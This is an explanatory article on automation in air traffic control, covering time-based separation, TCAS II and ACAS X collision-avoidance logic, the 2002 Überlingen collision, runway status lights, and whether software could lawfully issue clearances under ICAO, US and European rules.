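Most airports set the gap between aircraft on final approach in miles. A strong headwind slows aircraft over the ground, so the same gap takes longer to fly. At an airspeed of 140 knots, a 4-mile gap lasts 111 seconds in a 10-knot headwind and 144 seconds in a 40-knot one, which cuts landings from about 32 an hour to 25. Time-based separation keeps the gap at 111 seconds, so in the 40-knot headwind the distance shrinks to 3.1 miles. This is acceptable because strong wind also disperses wake turbulence faster.

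The software marks the required gap on the radar screen, and the controller positions the next aircraft behind the mark. Airport Technology reports that an enhanced version, in use at Heathrow since March 2018, also accounts for the gap closing as the leading aircraft slows in its last 4 miles. It added two landings an hour to Heathrow's roughly 40, an increase of about 5%, with no new taxiways or flight paths. Airport Technology also reports that airborne holding fell by 230,000 minutes (about a minute per arrival, if the figure is annual) and that cancellations because of headwinds have almost disappeared.

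The results come from the tool's operator and compare Heathrow with its own past, so differences in weather and schedules could explain some of the improvement. The gain in strong winds is still plausible because it follows from the arithmetic. In March 2026, the New York Democratic Congressional delegation (2026) urged the transportation secretary to begin the study of such "intelligent approach" tools that a House report had called for.

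If the marks disappear, controllers can return to fixed distances. But in a strong wind, aircraft already on approach may be closer together than those distances allow, so controllers have to widen the gaps or send an aircraft around.

### Why the controller still gives the clearance

A program that can detect a conflict and list ways to resolve it could, in principle, send one of them to the aircraft. Most programs do not, and the law is only part of the reason.

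Errors would do more harm if a program issued clearances instead of alerts. An unneeded alert takes a few seconds of a controller's attention, while an unneeded clearance moves an aircraft, perhaps towards a third one. If a program answered every alert in the Lyon test with an instruction, more than half of its instructions would be unnecessary. The 20-minute forecasts allow more time, but a program that acted on them would often be reacting to an error in the predicted wind.

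The program also lacks information that people pass on by voice. A pilot may have just asked to avoid a storm, or a controller may have arranged something with the next sector by phone and not yet entered it. If the crew says it can't comply, someone has to find another solution with less time left.

Another reason is independence. Conflict alert is useful because it checks a controller's work by a separate method, and the French authorities leave cleared heights out of the Lyon system partly for this reason. If one program both gave clearances and checked them, a wrong height in its data could make both the clearance and the check wrong. Designers could build two programs with separate data, but someone would have to settle any disagreements between them.

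These objections are strongest where forecasts are uncertain and mistakes are hard to reverse. Elsewhere software already completes many routine steps alone, although not every centre or airport has all of these functions:

| What the software does | What triggers it | How a person can intervene |
|---|---|---|
| Attaches a callsign to a radar track | Transponder data match a flight plan | Controller corrects the label |
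| Recalculates a flight's forecast | New position or newly entered clearance | Controller amends the entry |
| Sends flight details to the next centre | Flight nears the boundary | Either centre revises them |
| Offers a flight to the next sector | Flight nears the boundary | Receiving controller doesn't accept |
| Sends the next radio frequency by data link | Next sector accepts the flight | Crew declines, or controller calls by radio |
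| Reorders arrivals | New estimate, before the order freezes | Controller moves a flight |
| Moves the spacing mark on final approach | Change in wind or in the order of aircraft | Controller leaves a larger gap |
| Switches taxiway lights | Aircraft advances along an accepted route | Controller changes the route |

Most of this work is clerical, but some of it can cause harm. If the software attaches the wrong callsign to a track, the controller may give a sensible clearance to the wrong aircraft, and the other tools may not reveal the mistake until that aircraft starts to turn.

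## When does a machine's instruction outrank the controller's?

Conflict alert depends on a controller's response, but the Traffic Alert and Collision Avoidance System (TCAS II) aboard airliners instructs pilots directly. It tracks nearby aircraft and can order the pilots to climb, descend or hold a vertical rate. If the controller has ordered something else, the pilots must follow TCAS. Red lights at some American runways also take priority over a controller's clearance, though they can only stop traffic.

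International rules require TCAS II or its successor on turbine-powered aeroplanes that weigh more than 5.7 tonnes or may carry more than 19 passengers.

### Measuring distance in seconds

TCAS II interrogates the transponders of nearby aircraft by radio, about once a second when they are close. It calculates the distance from the time each reply takes to arrive. At 5 nautical miles, the signal takes about 62 microseconds for the round trip, plus a fixed delay in the transponder. The reply also contains the other aircraft's height, to the nearest 25 or 100 feet. TCAS can't detect an aircraft without a working transponder.

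TCAS II gives only vertical instructions, partly because it measures direction poorly. EUROCONTROL's *ACAS Guide* (2025) gives an error of up to 30 degrees on the pilots' traffic display, which would make ordering a turn risky. Katz, Moss and colleagues add in *Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems* (2025) that airliners generally manoeuvre better vertically than horizontally, and that a climb or descent keeps them on their route.

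TCAS measures urgency by dividing the distance between two aircraft by their closing speed. Two aircraft 5 nautical miles apart and closing at 900 knots, or a quarter of a mile a second, have 20 seconds left. If one is slowly overtaking the other and they are closing at 60 knots, they have five minutes.

A pure time limit would fail when aircraft drift together slowly. At 60 knots, a 35-second limit would allow them within 0.6 miles of each other before any warning, and a small turn could then cause a collision. TCAS therefore subtracts a safety term from the distance *r* before dividing:

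time = (r − D²/r) ÷ closing speed

Between 20,000 and 42,000 feet, D is 1.1 miles, and the slow pair triggers the limit at about 1.4 miles. At 900 knots, the correction changes the result by only about half a second. TCAS declares a threat only if the aircraft are also close in height or about to be.

The limits vary with height, because longer warnings near airports would produce too many alerts:

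| Height | Traffic advisory (seconds before closest approach) | Resolution advisory (seconds) | Vertical distance sought (feet) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000–2,350 feet above ground | 25 | 15 | 300 |
| 2,350 feet above ground to 5,000 feet | 30 | 20 | 300 |
| 5,000–10,000 feet | 40 | 25 | 350 |
| 10,000–20,000 feet | 45 | 30 | 400 |
| 20,000–42,000 feet | 48 | 35 | 600 |

At cruising height, a pair of aircraft closing at 900 knots would normally get a resolution advisory when they are almost 9 miles apart, about 35 seconds before they would meet. If one pilot takes 5 seconds to react and the aircraft takes 3 more to reach a climb rate of 1,500 feet a minute, it gains about 710 feet in that time. If the advisory came at 5 miles, it would gain only about 340 feet.

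### How two aircraft choose opposite directions

A traffic advisory, announced as "Traffic, traffic", prompts pilots to look for the other aircraft and prepare for a possible resolution advisory. They must not manoeuvre in response to a traffic advisory alone. Short- and medium-haul airliners get a traffic advisory about once every 14 flights, but a resolution advisory only about once every 3,000.

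TCAS II chooses a resolution advisory in two steps. It first calculates where a standard climb and a standard descent would put the aircraft at the point of closest approach, and normally picks the direction that leaves more vertical distance. It then picks the mildest instruction in that direction that provides the required distance. In an example from Katz and colleagues, stopping a climb would leave too little distance, but descending at 1,500 feet a minute would leave more than the required 400 feet, so TCAS orders that descent instead of a faster one.

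If both aircraft have TCAS, they must also avoid choosing the same direction. The first to declare a threat sends the other a restriction such as "do not pass above", and the second then selects a descent. If both choose at once and pick the same direction, the aircraft with the higher transponder address, a fixed identification number, reverses its choice. Pilots and controllers take no part in this coordination.

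TCAS repeats the calculation every second and can strengthen, weaken or reverse an advisory. Pilots have 5 seconds to respond to the first advisory and 2.5 seconds to respond to a stronger or reversed one. TCAS issues no resolution advisories below about 1,000 feet above the ground, so it could not order a manoeuvre before the 2025 collision near Washington.

### Two instructions over Überlingen

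On the night of 1 July 2002, a Bashkirian Airlines Tupolev Tu-154 and a DHL Boeing 757 were approaching each other at 36,000 feet over Überlingen, in southern Germany. One controller in Zurich was responsible for both while also handling another aircraft at a second workstation. Maintenance work had disabled the conflict alert on the radar display.

The sequence below follows the BFU's *Investigation Report AX001-1-2/02* (2004), by Germany's air accident investigators.

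| Seconds before collision | Event |
|---|---|
| 50 | Both crews get a traffic advisory |
| 43 | The controller tells the Tupolev to descend |
| 36 | TCAS tells the Tupolev to climb and the Boeing to descend; the Boeing's crew complies |
| 29 | The controller repeats the instruction to the Tupolev |
| 22 | TCAS tells the Boeing to descend faster |
| 13 | The Boeing's crew reports a "TCAS descent" |
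| 8 | TCAS tells the Tupolev to climb faster |
| 0 | The aircraft collide at 34,890 feet |

In the Tupolev, one pilot pointed out that TCAS was saying "climb". Another replied, "He is guiding us down", meaning the controller, and the crew kept descending. All 71 people on the two aircraft died. According to the FAA's *Tupolev TU154M and Boeing 757-200*, there were 60 passengers and nine crew on the Tupolev and two pilots on the Boeing.

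The collision would probably have been avoided if both crews had followed the controller or both had followed their onboard advisories. The Tupolev lost 1,110 feet in its descent, so if the Boeing had stayed level, the Tupolev should have passed roughly that far below it. If the Tupolev had climbed, the gap would have been even larger. The controller acted much too late to preserve the required separation, but his instruction led to the collision only in combination with the advisory on the Boeing, which he didn't know about.

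Swissinfo's *Crash report blames controller and Russian pilots* reported that investigators held both the controller and the pilots responsible. But FlightGlobal's *Only the crew of 757 involved in Ueberlingen collision avoids criticism* reported that the BFU found the international procedures for responding to TCAS advisories ambiguous, and that national regulators and manufacturers had interpreted them differently. The Tupolev's manual described following the controller as the main protection and TCAS as an additional aid.

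### Who prevails now

The BFU recommended in October 2002 that pilots follow a resolution advisory (RA) regardless of the controller's instructions, and ICAO rewrote its procedures along these lines in 2003. Pilots must now "follow the RA even if there is a conflict" with a controller's instruction. Once a pilot reports an RA, the controller must not try to change that aircraft's flight path until the crew announces that the conflict is over. European law contains the same rule.

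The controller also stops being responsible for separating that aircraft from others affected by its manoeuvre. The controller becomes responsible again when the crew reports that it has resumed its clearance, or when it reports that it is about to do so and accepts a new clearance. If two aircraft are very close and neither crew has reported an advisory, EUROCONTROL recommends that the controller turn them instead of changing their heights, because a turn won't counteract a vertical advisory.

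It makes sense to favour TCAS because it tracks nearby aircraft and coordinates with them faster than a controller can. It updates its tracks every second, while ground radar updates every 4 to 10 seconds. It also sends its choice of direction to the other aircraft immediately. A controller usually learns of an advisory when a busy pilot finds time to mention it. Some countries display advisories on controllers' screens, but the display can lag by several seconds and show an instruction that TCAS has since changed.

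The advisory overrides the controller's instruction, but the pilot may refuse it if following it would endanger the aircraft. Warnings about a stall, wind shear or the ground take precedence over it. Even a pilot who can't comply must not manoeuvre in the opposite direction, since the other aircraft may be going that way. According to FAA guidance quoted by the Flight Safety Foundation, a crew that doesn't respond "effectively takes responsibility for achieving safe separation".

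Giving one machine priority over another can create a problem. False satellite navigation signals can trigger a ground warning at cruising height, and TCAS then withholds resolution advisories until 10 seconds after the warning ends. A fault not directly related to collision avoidance can thus remove the last protection against a collision.

### How often pilots comply

Pilots follow these orders less often than the rule suggests. EUROCONTROL examined radar recordings covering about 9 million flight hours over the busiest part of Europe, during which crews received 1,242 initial resolution advisories. Of those that called for a response and lasted at least 8 seconds, crews had followed 55% correctly by the eighth second. After 12 seconds the figure was 54%.

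Some of the other 45% did respond to TCAS, but too weakly or too strongly, and some moved in the opposite direction. Radar also measures a sudden manoeuvre less precisely than the aircraft's own recorder. The result is still worrying, because EUROCONTROL considers the pilot's response the most important single factor in how well TCAS performs. In 84% of the encounters, only one aircraft received an advisory, so the other crew had no instruction that might have compensated for a poor response.

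Pilots may have learned to doubt TCAS advisories because more than two-thirds of those in Europe come while the aircraft still have the separation that air traffic control requires. As with conflict alert, many involve an aircraft about to level off. TCAS doesn't use the height selected on the autopilot, so it can't account for the planned level-off. But a pilot can't safely judge in the moment whether such an advisory is necessary.

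Poor wording also caused errors. An older version of TCAS announced "Adjust vertical speed, adjust" to tell pilots to climb or descend more slowly. *TCAS II version 7.1* reports many cases in which pilots climbed or descended faster instead. The current version replaces the phrase with "Level off, level off", according to an FAA booklet. It also checks whether its own aircraft is following the instruction. If the aircraft isn't, the software stops calculating as though it were, which makes a useful reversal of the instruction more likely in an encounter like Überlingen.

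Some Airbus aircraft can carry out an advisory automatically. If the autopilot is on, it flies the required climb or descent while the pilots monitor it, and they can take over. Airbus has built this function into every A350 and A380, into A330s since 2012, and into A320-family aircraft since 2017. In September 2021, about a third of A330s and 31% of the A320 family were using it.

An aircraft with this function follows the instruction unless the pilots intervene, much as at the sixth level of Sheridan and Verplank's scale, while an aircraft without it does nothing if they freeze. EUROCONTROL says the automatic response is designed to be at least as good as a manual one. The crew still has to tell the controller about the deviation.

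A related function is meant to prevent a resolution advisory. After a traffic advisory, it slows the climb or descent of an aircraft nearing its selected level. This can conflict with a controller's instruction to maintain a particular rate, so the pilot may have to override the function.

### ACAS X and its table of costs

TCAS II contains many if-then rules. *Model-Based Optimization of Airborne Collision Avoidance Logic* (Kochenderfer, 2010) notes that engineers hand-crafted them over many years, and that they include some "whose justification has been lost". Changing one rule can have unexpected effects on the others.

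Its successor, ACAS X, uses a table calculated before the aircraft flies. The version for airliners, ACAS Xa, describes an encounter by five variables: the difference in height between the two aircraft, each one's vertical rate, the time until they lose horizontal separation, and the previous advisory. Each combination of their values is a state. The possible actions are to issue one of the advisories or to issue none.

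Designers assign a large cost to a collision and small costs to issuing, strengthening or reversing an advisory. They also build a probabilistic model of what happens next, with random accelerations by the other aircraft and variable delays by the pilot. For each state *s* and action *a*, the expected cost is

Q(s, a) = c(s, a) + Σ P(s′ | s, a) × min Q(s′, a′)

Here c is the immediate cost, P is the probability of moving to state s′, and the last term is the cost of the best action *a′* available there. Dynamic programming solves the equation backwards from the moment of closest approach.

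Suppose the penalty is 1,000 points for a collision and 10 for an advisory. With 15 seconds left and the aircraft at the same height, doing nothing gives a 50% chance of collision, an expected penalty of 500. A climb reduces the chance to 4%, for a total of 40 + 10 = 50, so the climb has the lower penalty in the table. If the other aircraft has moved clear by then, the penalty for doing nothing is zero.

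At 25 seconds before closest approach, climbing at once leaves a 0.1% chance of collision and carries a penalty of 1 + 10 = 11. If there is a 10% chance that the other aircraft will still be at the same height ten seconds later, waiting carries a penalty of 0.1 × 50 = 5, so waiting is better. At 40%, the penalty for waiting rises to 20, so climbing is better. The break-even point is 22%. These figures are invented, but real tables make the same trade-off. They often delay an advisory for two level aircraft at nearly the same height until it becomes clearer which will be above.

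ACAS X can't determine the exact state in flight because its measurements contain errors, so it averages the penalty for each action over the likely states. Suppose one state has a 70% chance of being correct, with a penalty of 20 for climbing and 60 for descending. Another has a 30% chance, with penalties of 90 and 10. The average penalty is 41 for climbing and 45 for descending, so ACAS X orders a climb. The software doesn't learn in flight, and the same inputs always produce the same advisory.

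Researchers tested ACAS X with simulated encounters, searched for its most likely failures, and flew 279 scripted encounters during development. Airline pilots then used it in ordinary operations for nine months. The tuning alone took 15 months. This testing was extensive, but it couldn't cover every possible encounter, because encounters can develop in more ways than anyone can simulate.

EUROCONTROL compared the two systems in simulations based on European traffic. The risk ratio is the collision risk with a system divided by the risk without it.

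| | TCAS II | ACAS Xa |
|---|---|---|
| Risk ratio | 4.9% | 3.7–4.2% |
| Resolution advisories in 12 million simulated flight hours | 1,624 | 638 |
| Very close encounters that trigger an advisory | 97% | 85% |
| Encounters with an unequipped aircraft and under 5 seconds' notice from a traffic advisory | 71 | 104 |

EUROCONTROL puts the safety improvement at 16% to 24% when pilots follow their advisories, and at about 47% when one pilot doesn't. The 47% figure may matter more because pilots often fail to comply. The roughly 60% fall in advisories could also help if it leads pilots to take the remaining ones more seriously, but a simulation can't show that. American studies found a 20% improvement in safety and 65% fewer alerts.

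TCAS II did slightly better than ACAS Xa between 5,000 and 13,500 feet when both aircraft had a collision avoidance system. In the close encounters where ACAS Xa stayed silent, the aircraft were converging very slowly, and EUROCONTROL found no harm to safety from these encounters. All these results come from models and depend heavily on their assumptions about how aircraft and pilots behave. Katz and colleagues, some of whom helped develop ACAS X, cite earlier modelling in which TCAS reduced the risk 62-fold when both aircraft had it and both crews responded. EUROCONTROL's 4.9%, by comparison, amounts to a 20-fold reduction.

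Regulators have approved ACAS Xa, but TCAS II is still the usual equipment. ICAO's *Amendment 91 to Annex 10 Volume IV* added ACAS Xa to the international standards from November 2022. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2025/343* (2025) changed the European Union's rules, and the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) accepts either system. The two systems can coordinate, so airlines don't have to switch at the same time. As of April 2025, Airbus's automatic response wasn't yet available with ACAS Xa, so an airline that chose ACAS Xa for its better table had to give up the more reliable way of carrying out its instructions.

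### Red lights on the runway

A similar rule applies to runway status lights at 20 large American airports. Unlike stop bars, these lights switch on and off automatically, using the airport's surface surveillance.

There are two main kinds of runway status lights. Runway entrance lights, set in the taxiway where it meets the runway, turn red when an aircraft is landing or taking off at speed. For a landing, they come on when the aircraft is about a mile from the runway. The lights at each junction go out a few seconds before the aircraft passes, so that waiting traffic isn't held longer than necessary. Take-off hold lights, set in the runway, turn red in front of an aircraft lined up for departure if something else is on the runway or about to enter it.

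In its manual for pilots, the FAA instructs crews to stop when they see red runway status lights, even if they have a clearance to cross or take off, and to tell the controller why. A crew that can't stop safely must use its own judgement. When the lights go out, the crew still needs a clearance. Dark lights may mean that the runway is free, that the system is off, or that it has failed to detect a vehicle.

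This design limits the harm from either kind of error. A false red light delays an aircraft or, at worst, causes an unnecessary rejected take-off. A missing red light leaves the crew relying on the controller's clearance, as they would at an airport without the system. If the lights could also grant permission, they could send an aircraft into a truck that the system had failed to detect.

### Would the same argument cover routine separation?

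Advisories and runway status lights have several features in common, but routine separation has few of them:

| | Resolution advisory | Runway status lights | Routine separation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time to act | 15–35 seconds | Seconds | Usually minutes |
| Task | Avoid the aircraft about to collide | Keep traffic off an occupied runway | Keep all traffic apart and moving |
| Possible outputs | A few vertical instructions | Red or dark | Any mix of heading, height, speed and route |
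| If the machine produces nothing | Controller's clearance still applies | Controller's clearance still applies | Nobody may be separating the aircraft |

Lack of time is the best reason to let a machine overrule a controller. At Überlingen, the controller's first instruction and the advisories came seven seconds apart, too close for anyone to compare them. When a conflict is ten minutes away, someone can compare the options, so a program would have to make better decisions to justify giving it priority.

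Advisories can also be crude because they are rare. Climbing to avoid one aircraft may create a conflict with another, which is acceptable when the alternative is a likely collision. Over the busiest part of Europe, crews received one advisory per 7,250 flight hours. If controllers give each flight five instructions an hour, they give about 36,000 for every advisory. If a program gave all those instructions and they caused side effects as often as advisories do, it would cause far more trouble, without an imminent collision to justify it.

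The method behind ACAS X doesn't scale up directly either. Four of its five variables, with 20 possible values each, make 160,000 combinations. Ten aircraft, each with three numbers for position and three for velocity, need 60 variables, which at 20 values each make about 10⁷⁸ combinations. Designers could divide the traffic into pairs, as ACAS X does when it faces several threats, but sensible decisions about each pair can still produce a bad result for the sector as a whole. Katz and colleagues mention deep reinforcement learning, which trains a neural network by trial and error, as a way to avoid a table, but they warn that such methods are often brittle.

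ICAO requires air traffic control to provide the same separation whether or not an aircraft has collision avoidance equipment, so a separation program can't be counted as safer because TCAS might catch its mistakes. A program that relied on TCAS would make the last defence part of normal operations, even though pilots respond correctly to little more than half of TCAS orders.

A rule on whose instruction prevails would be easier to extend, since pilots already have to follow clearances once they accept them. The argument from TCAS could also cover some narrow parts of routine separation. For example, a program might be allowed only to stop an aircraft's climb 1,000 feet below crossing traffic, with a controller still responsible for everything else. It would have few possible outputs, and engineers could test it on millions of recorded crossings. They would still have to show that stopping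 the climb didn't leave the aircraft in the way of other traffic.

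## Can a machine lawfully give a clearance?

Suppose an en route centre wants to adopt such a stop-climb program. The software would send the crew a data-link message to level off at 31,000 feet without a controller seeing it first.

Four kinds of limit could prevent a machine from giving a clearance. A law could expressly ban machine decisions. It could reserve the task for a licensed person, which would exclude a program without mentioning one. It could require someone to approve the changed system before use. Or officials could have a policy against it.

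None of the main international, American or European rules expressly bans a machine from giving a clearance. The usual obstacle is a rule written for licensed people. Removing that obstacle in the European Union means amending EU regulations, whereas the FAA could remove much of it for American en route centres by amending its own orders.

### International rules give the duty to a unit

The 2013 version of ICAO's *Annex 11* requires an air traffic control unit to work out where aircraft are relative to each other, issue clearances that prevent collisions, and coordinate those clearances with other units. A unit is a tower, an approach control unit or an area control centre, so the duty falls on an organisation. These clauses do not specify how the unit produces a clearance.

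Under the annex, one unit can't transfer responsibility for an aircraft without the next unit's consent, but the two can agree in advance that no reply counts as consent. A unit may thus become responsible for a flight without anyone there doing anything at that moment.

ICAO's detailed procedures, *Air Traffic Management (PANS-ATM)* (Doc 4444, 2016), also have units issue clearances, but some of the rules are written as though a person is doing the work. When a crew reads back a spoken clearance, the controller must listen and correct any mistake immediately. If a crew can't keep to an assigned speed or rate of climb, the controller must find another way to separate the aircraft. The readback rule matters less for the stop-climb program, because a data-link clearance needs no spoken readback unless the responsible authority requires one.

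Both documents require a safety assessment before a significant change. Under Doc 4444, a unit may introduce new equipment only after the assessment has shown an acceptable level of safety. The assessors must consider how well a controller can intervene. If they can't express safety in numbers, they may rely on operational judgement. This gives national authorities a lot of discretion.

ICAO's rules are addressed to governments, which must notify ICAO when their practice differs from a standard in an annex. Doc 4444 has a lower status than the annexes. International rules alone therefore wouldn't stop a country from letting a program give clearances, though the first country to do so would have to explain to foreign airlines who or what was clearing their aircraft.

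### The United States: regulation in towers, agency orders elsewhere

American pilots would probably have to follow a clearance issued by a program. Section 91.123 of the federal aviation regulations, *Compliance with ATC clearances and instructions* (eCFR), requires pilots to follow clearances and makes no exception for one that software composed. A pilot who is unsure about a clearance must immediately ask air traffic control for clarification, so the control centre would need a person or another program that could answer.

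The rules on who may control traffic are stricter, at least in towers. Under Part 65 (eCFR, *Certification*), no person may act as a tower operator "unless he or she" holds an FAA credential with a tower rating or a tower operator certificate. A program cannot qualify for the certificate, because an applicant must be at least 18, be of good moral character, speak English clearly enough for the radio and pass a written test.

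It's less clear whether Part 65 forbids a program to do the work. Read literally, it restricts only persons, and software isn't a person. But that reading would let an employer avoid the licensing rules by replacing a licensed controller with a machine, which would defeat their purpose. A court would more likely ask who was acting as the tower operator when the program sent the clearance, and whether that person had a licence. Having a qualified controller supervise the program wouldn't settle the matter by itself, since even a trainee working under one must hold a certificate or credential.

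Part 65 has no equivalent rule for en route centres. When the FAA changed the system in 2015, it explained that only tower controllers had needed the certificate. The FAA's own tower controllers now hold a credential instead, but its *CTO Specific FAQs* confirms that non-federal tower operators still need the certificate. Agency orders govern the credentials, according to the FAA's *Air Traffic Safety Oversight Credentialing and Control Tower Operator Certification Programs* (2018). The FAA can amend these orders without the public consultation that a change to Part 65 would normally require.

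At an en route centre, the program would therefore mainly conflict with the controllers' manual, Order JO 7110.65. FAA's *Introduction* addresses the manual to "persons providing air traffic control services" and requires them to use their best judgement in situations it doesn't cover. Under FAA's *General Control*, controllers' first priority is to separate aircraft and issue safety alerts. A controller must issue an alert when they judge that an aircraft is unsafely close to another, and may not assume that a colleague has already done so. Under the manual, controllers should also prefer automation procedures where workload and equipment permit, but this concerns how they work and doesn't authorise a program to work in their place.

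The FAA updates the manual every 24 weeks. The next full edition takes effect on 24 December 2026, which is also the deadline for signing changes that will take effect on 10 June 2027. This schedule would allow the agency to rewrite the manual for the stop-climb program in about six months, but coordinating a change often takes several months before anyone signs it, and the FAA doesn't change a procedure in the manual until the operational software can support it. The program would also have to pass the agency's safety process, in which one part of the FAA would ask another for approval.

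### Europe's licensing rules cover every kind of controller

*Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2017/373* (2017) governs the organisations that provide air traffic services in the European Union. It has separate provisions on assessing the safety of changes and on controllers' licences and medical certificates. A provider that wants to change its system must notify its national authority. If the authority decides to review the change, the provider can't put it into service without approval.

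The European Commission's *Commission Regulation (EU) 2015/340* (2015) governs controllers' licences and treats a licence as proof of competence. Controllers may use a licence only while its ratings, endorsements and medical certificate are valid. An annex to the regulation requires controllers who doubt their ability to work safely to stop work and tell their employer. Students also need a licence, which allows them to control traffic only under an instructor's supervision, according to SKYbrary's *Regulation 2015/340*.

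These rules, like those in the United States, restrict who may work as a controller and don't address software directly. But they apply to en route centres and approach units as well as towers, and neither a provider nor a national authority can waive them just because it trusts a new tool. The EU's common rules of the air also require the controller to check spoken readbacks, which makes this international procedure from Doc 4444 binding law in the EU.

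Much of the remaining detail is easier to change. One respondent to a consultation published by EASA complained that a single provision on clearances came with 21 "acceptable means of compliance" and 26 pieces of guidance, mostly copied from Doc 4444. A provider may propose another way of complying with the regulation, so it could challenge an assumption in this material without waiting for new legislation.

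EASA is preparing broader changes, partly because of the EU AI Act. EASA's *Artificial intelligence trustworthiness* lists 17 sets of rules that the agency intends to amend, including both regulations above. EASA is basing the amendments on its guidance for AI that assists people or works in a team with them (Levels 1 and 2), so they are unlikely to permit a program to act without a controller.

The United Kingdom kept these regulations when it left the EU. Its version of the common rules, *Air traffic control clearances*, also has units issue clearances. The Civil Aviation Authority reviews changed systems, and the British government can amend the licensing rules without consulting the EU's 27 member states. The Transport Act 2000 places the duty to maintain a safe system on NATS, the company licensed to run en route control, rather than on individual controllers.

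| | Express ban | Duty of a licensed person | Prior approval | Main obstacle to the stop-climb program |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ICAO | None | Assumed in some procedures | Safety assessment | None that is decisive |
| US towers | None | In federal regulation | FAA safety process | Part 65 |
| US en route centres | None | In agency orders | FAA safety process | The FAA's own orders and policy |
| European Union | None | In EU regulation | National authority, if it reviews the change | Controller licensing |
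| United Kingdom | None | In retained EU regulation | Civil Aviation Authority, if it reviews the change | Controller licensing |

A centre might try to satisfy the licensing rules by having a controller approve a whole class of clearances in advance. At the start of a shift, the controller would authorise the program to stop any climb 1,000 feet below crossing traffic, and each message would then go out on the controller's authority. Some centres already send frequency changes automatically, which is a loose precedent because a frequency change fits Doc 4444's definition of an instruction as a directive requiring a pilot to take a specific action.

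But changing frequency doesn't alter an aircraft's path, and the next sector has just agreed to take the flight. A controller who approved a thousand possible level-offs at 07:00 couldn't know which aircraft would be involved at 11:00 or what else would be near them. The clearance would be given in a licensed controller's name without that controller having judged the actual situation, and regulators might reasonably refuse to accept this as compliance.

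### How much the official promises cover

American officials have repeatedly promised that AI won't replace controllers. When CBS News asked Transportation Secretary Sean Duffy about the possibility in April 2026, he called AI a tool and answered, "hell no, that's not gonna happen" (*Transportation Secretary Duffy on concerns of AI replacing air traffic controllers*). According to Quartz (2026), Duffy was then asking Congress for $6 billion to $10 billion to bring AI into air traffic control. The software would find scheduling problems up to 45 days ahead and suggest moving flights by a few minutes.

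Two of the three companies competing to build SMART, Thales and Air Space Intelligence, similarly said the project wouldn't take over controllers' second-by-second decisions, according to *How the FAA wants to use artificial intelligence* (Ogozalek and Pawlyk, 2026). The third, Palantir, declined to comment.

At a dinner on 15 September, Duffy said AI would enter the airspace in "a slow roll", first giving controllers information such as routes around bad weather (Ryan, 2026, *Duffy*). This is narrower than the April promise because it covers only the first uses and leaves later ones open.

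Even the April promise wouldn't rule out the stop-climb program. The FAA could keep every controller and still let software send some clearances. It could also keep its promise to current employees but hire fewer people later. A more useful commitment would specify which decisions software may not make alone.

None of these statements is binding. Duffy or a later secretary could withdraw them at any time. To make them last, Congress would have to pass a law or the FAA would have to write them into a regulation. The lawmakers who object to SMART have so far relied mainly on letters, a request for an audit and a hearing, none of which can stop the FAA from giving software more authority.

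A collective agreement is also unlikely to contain a ban. Under US labour law, a federal agency may choose whether to bargain over "the technology, methods, and means of performing work". The controllers' union can insist on negotiating how a change affects its members, such as their training or reassignment, but it can't force the FAA to negotiate over whether to buy the machine. Federal employees also can't legally strike. Controllers in much of Europe can, which probably gives them more influence over new technology than any clause in the licensing rules does.

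### What controllers and advocates of automation want

The National Air Traffic Controllers Association (NATCA), which represents American controllers, has generally supported new equipment and asked to help design it. Its complaint that the FAA failed to consult it about SMART fits that position, since a union that wanted to block automation altogether would have less reason to ask for a role in the design.

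The International Federation of Air Traffic Controllers' Associations (IFATCA) holds that automation should support controllers and leave them in control. It also wants controllers' legal responsibility to be clearly defined when they work with automated systems. Controllers have an interest in keeping their jobs, but this second demand would be sensible even if no jobs were at risk, because a controller can't fairly answer for a calculation that nobody in the control room can check.

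Some engineers have long wanted to automate more of air traffic control. In the 1980s the FAA planned a system called AERA in which computers would eventually separate en route traffic, but it never built that final stage. In 2001 NASA researcher Heinz Erzberger proposed a ground computer that would work out conflict-free routes and send them directly to aircraft by data link. A separate program would watch for imminent conflicts, and controllers would handle the exceptions. His main argument was that the number of aircraft one controller can follow limits how much traffic a sector can take.

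That argument is strongest where sectors are full and controllers are scarce, as in much of Europe in summer. It shows that keeping a person responsible for every clearance delays passengers, but it doesn't establish that a computer would separate the traffic safely.

### Who answers for a bad recommendation

For now, the person who accepts a program's advice, or their employer, is generally responsible for the result. Klawans (2026), in *Concerns fly as AI is integrated into air traffic control*, relays a description of SMART's output as recommendations that controllers may "heed or ignore". Because controllers have that choice, they are also responsible for it.

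In the United States, victims of a controller's mistake sue the federal government under the Federal Tort Claims Act and normally can't sue the controller personally. They have to show that the controller was negligent, and a breach of the manual is strong evidence of that. After the 2025 collision near Washington, the government admitted liability in court, mainly because the controller had not followed the procedures for letting pilots keep themselves apart by sight and the Army helicopter crew had failed to avoid the airliner.

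Suppose a tool recommends a descent to 30,000 feet, the controller agrees, and the aircraft nearly hits another at that level. If the other aircraft was plainly visible on the radar screen, a careful controller would have refused, so the tool's advice is a poor excuse. But the controller may have done nothing wrong if the same faulty data affected both the tool and the screen. Anyone injured would then have to look for negligence by those who supplied, tested or maintained the system.

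Rejecting good advice, by contrast, causes no harm by itself. Suppose the tool recommends a turn and the controller orders a descent instead. Nobody has a claim if the descent keeps the aircraft apart. If it leads to a collision, the claimants must show that the descent was careless, not merely that the turn would have been better. But the computer's log would record that a safe option was on the screen, and a judge who knew about the collision might find that hard to disregard.

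This could make controllers reluctant to refuse advice. They can blame the tool if they follow a bad recommendation, but they have to defend the decision alone if they refuse a good one. An employer that relies on controllers to catch the tool's errors should therefore promise not to punish a reasonable refusal that turns out badly. EU law already protects aviation staff from punishment by their employers for honest mistakes they report. This protection doesn't cover gross negligence or prevent criminal prosecution under national law.

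There seems to be no judgment yet about a controller who followed or rejected a program's recommendation. The closest case is Überlingen, where a controller and a machine gave opposite instructions, and courts in three countries spread the responsibility widely:

- A German court held in 2006 that Germany was liable to Bashkirian Airlines, because it had never validly transferred control of the airspace to Skyguide, the Swiss company that employed the controller.
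- A Swiss court convicted four Skyguide employees of negligent homicide in 2007. None of them was the controller on duty, whom a bereaved father had killed in 2004.
- Spanish courts ordered two manufacturers of TCAS to compensate some of the victims' families after finding the equipment defective, and Spain's Supreme Court upheld their liability in 2015.

The Spanish judgment is the most relevant to automation because the manufacturers had to pay even though the Tupolev's crew had disobeyed its TCAS. A company that sells control centres a program therefore can't assume that human error will protect it from liability. The German judgment treated air traffic control as a public power that a state has to delegate properly, even to a company full of licensed controllers. A state that gave this power to a program would be wise to put the delegation in a statute.

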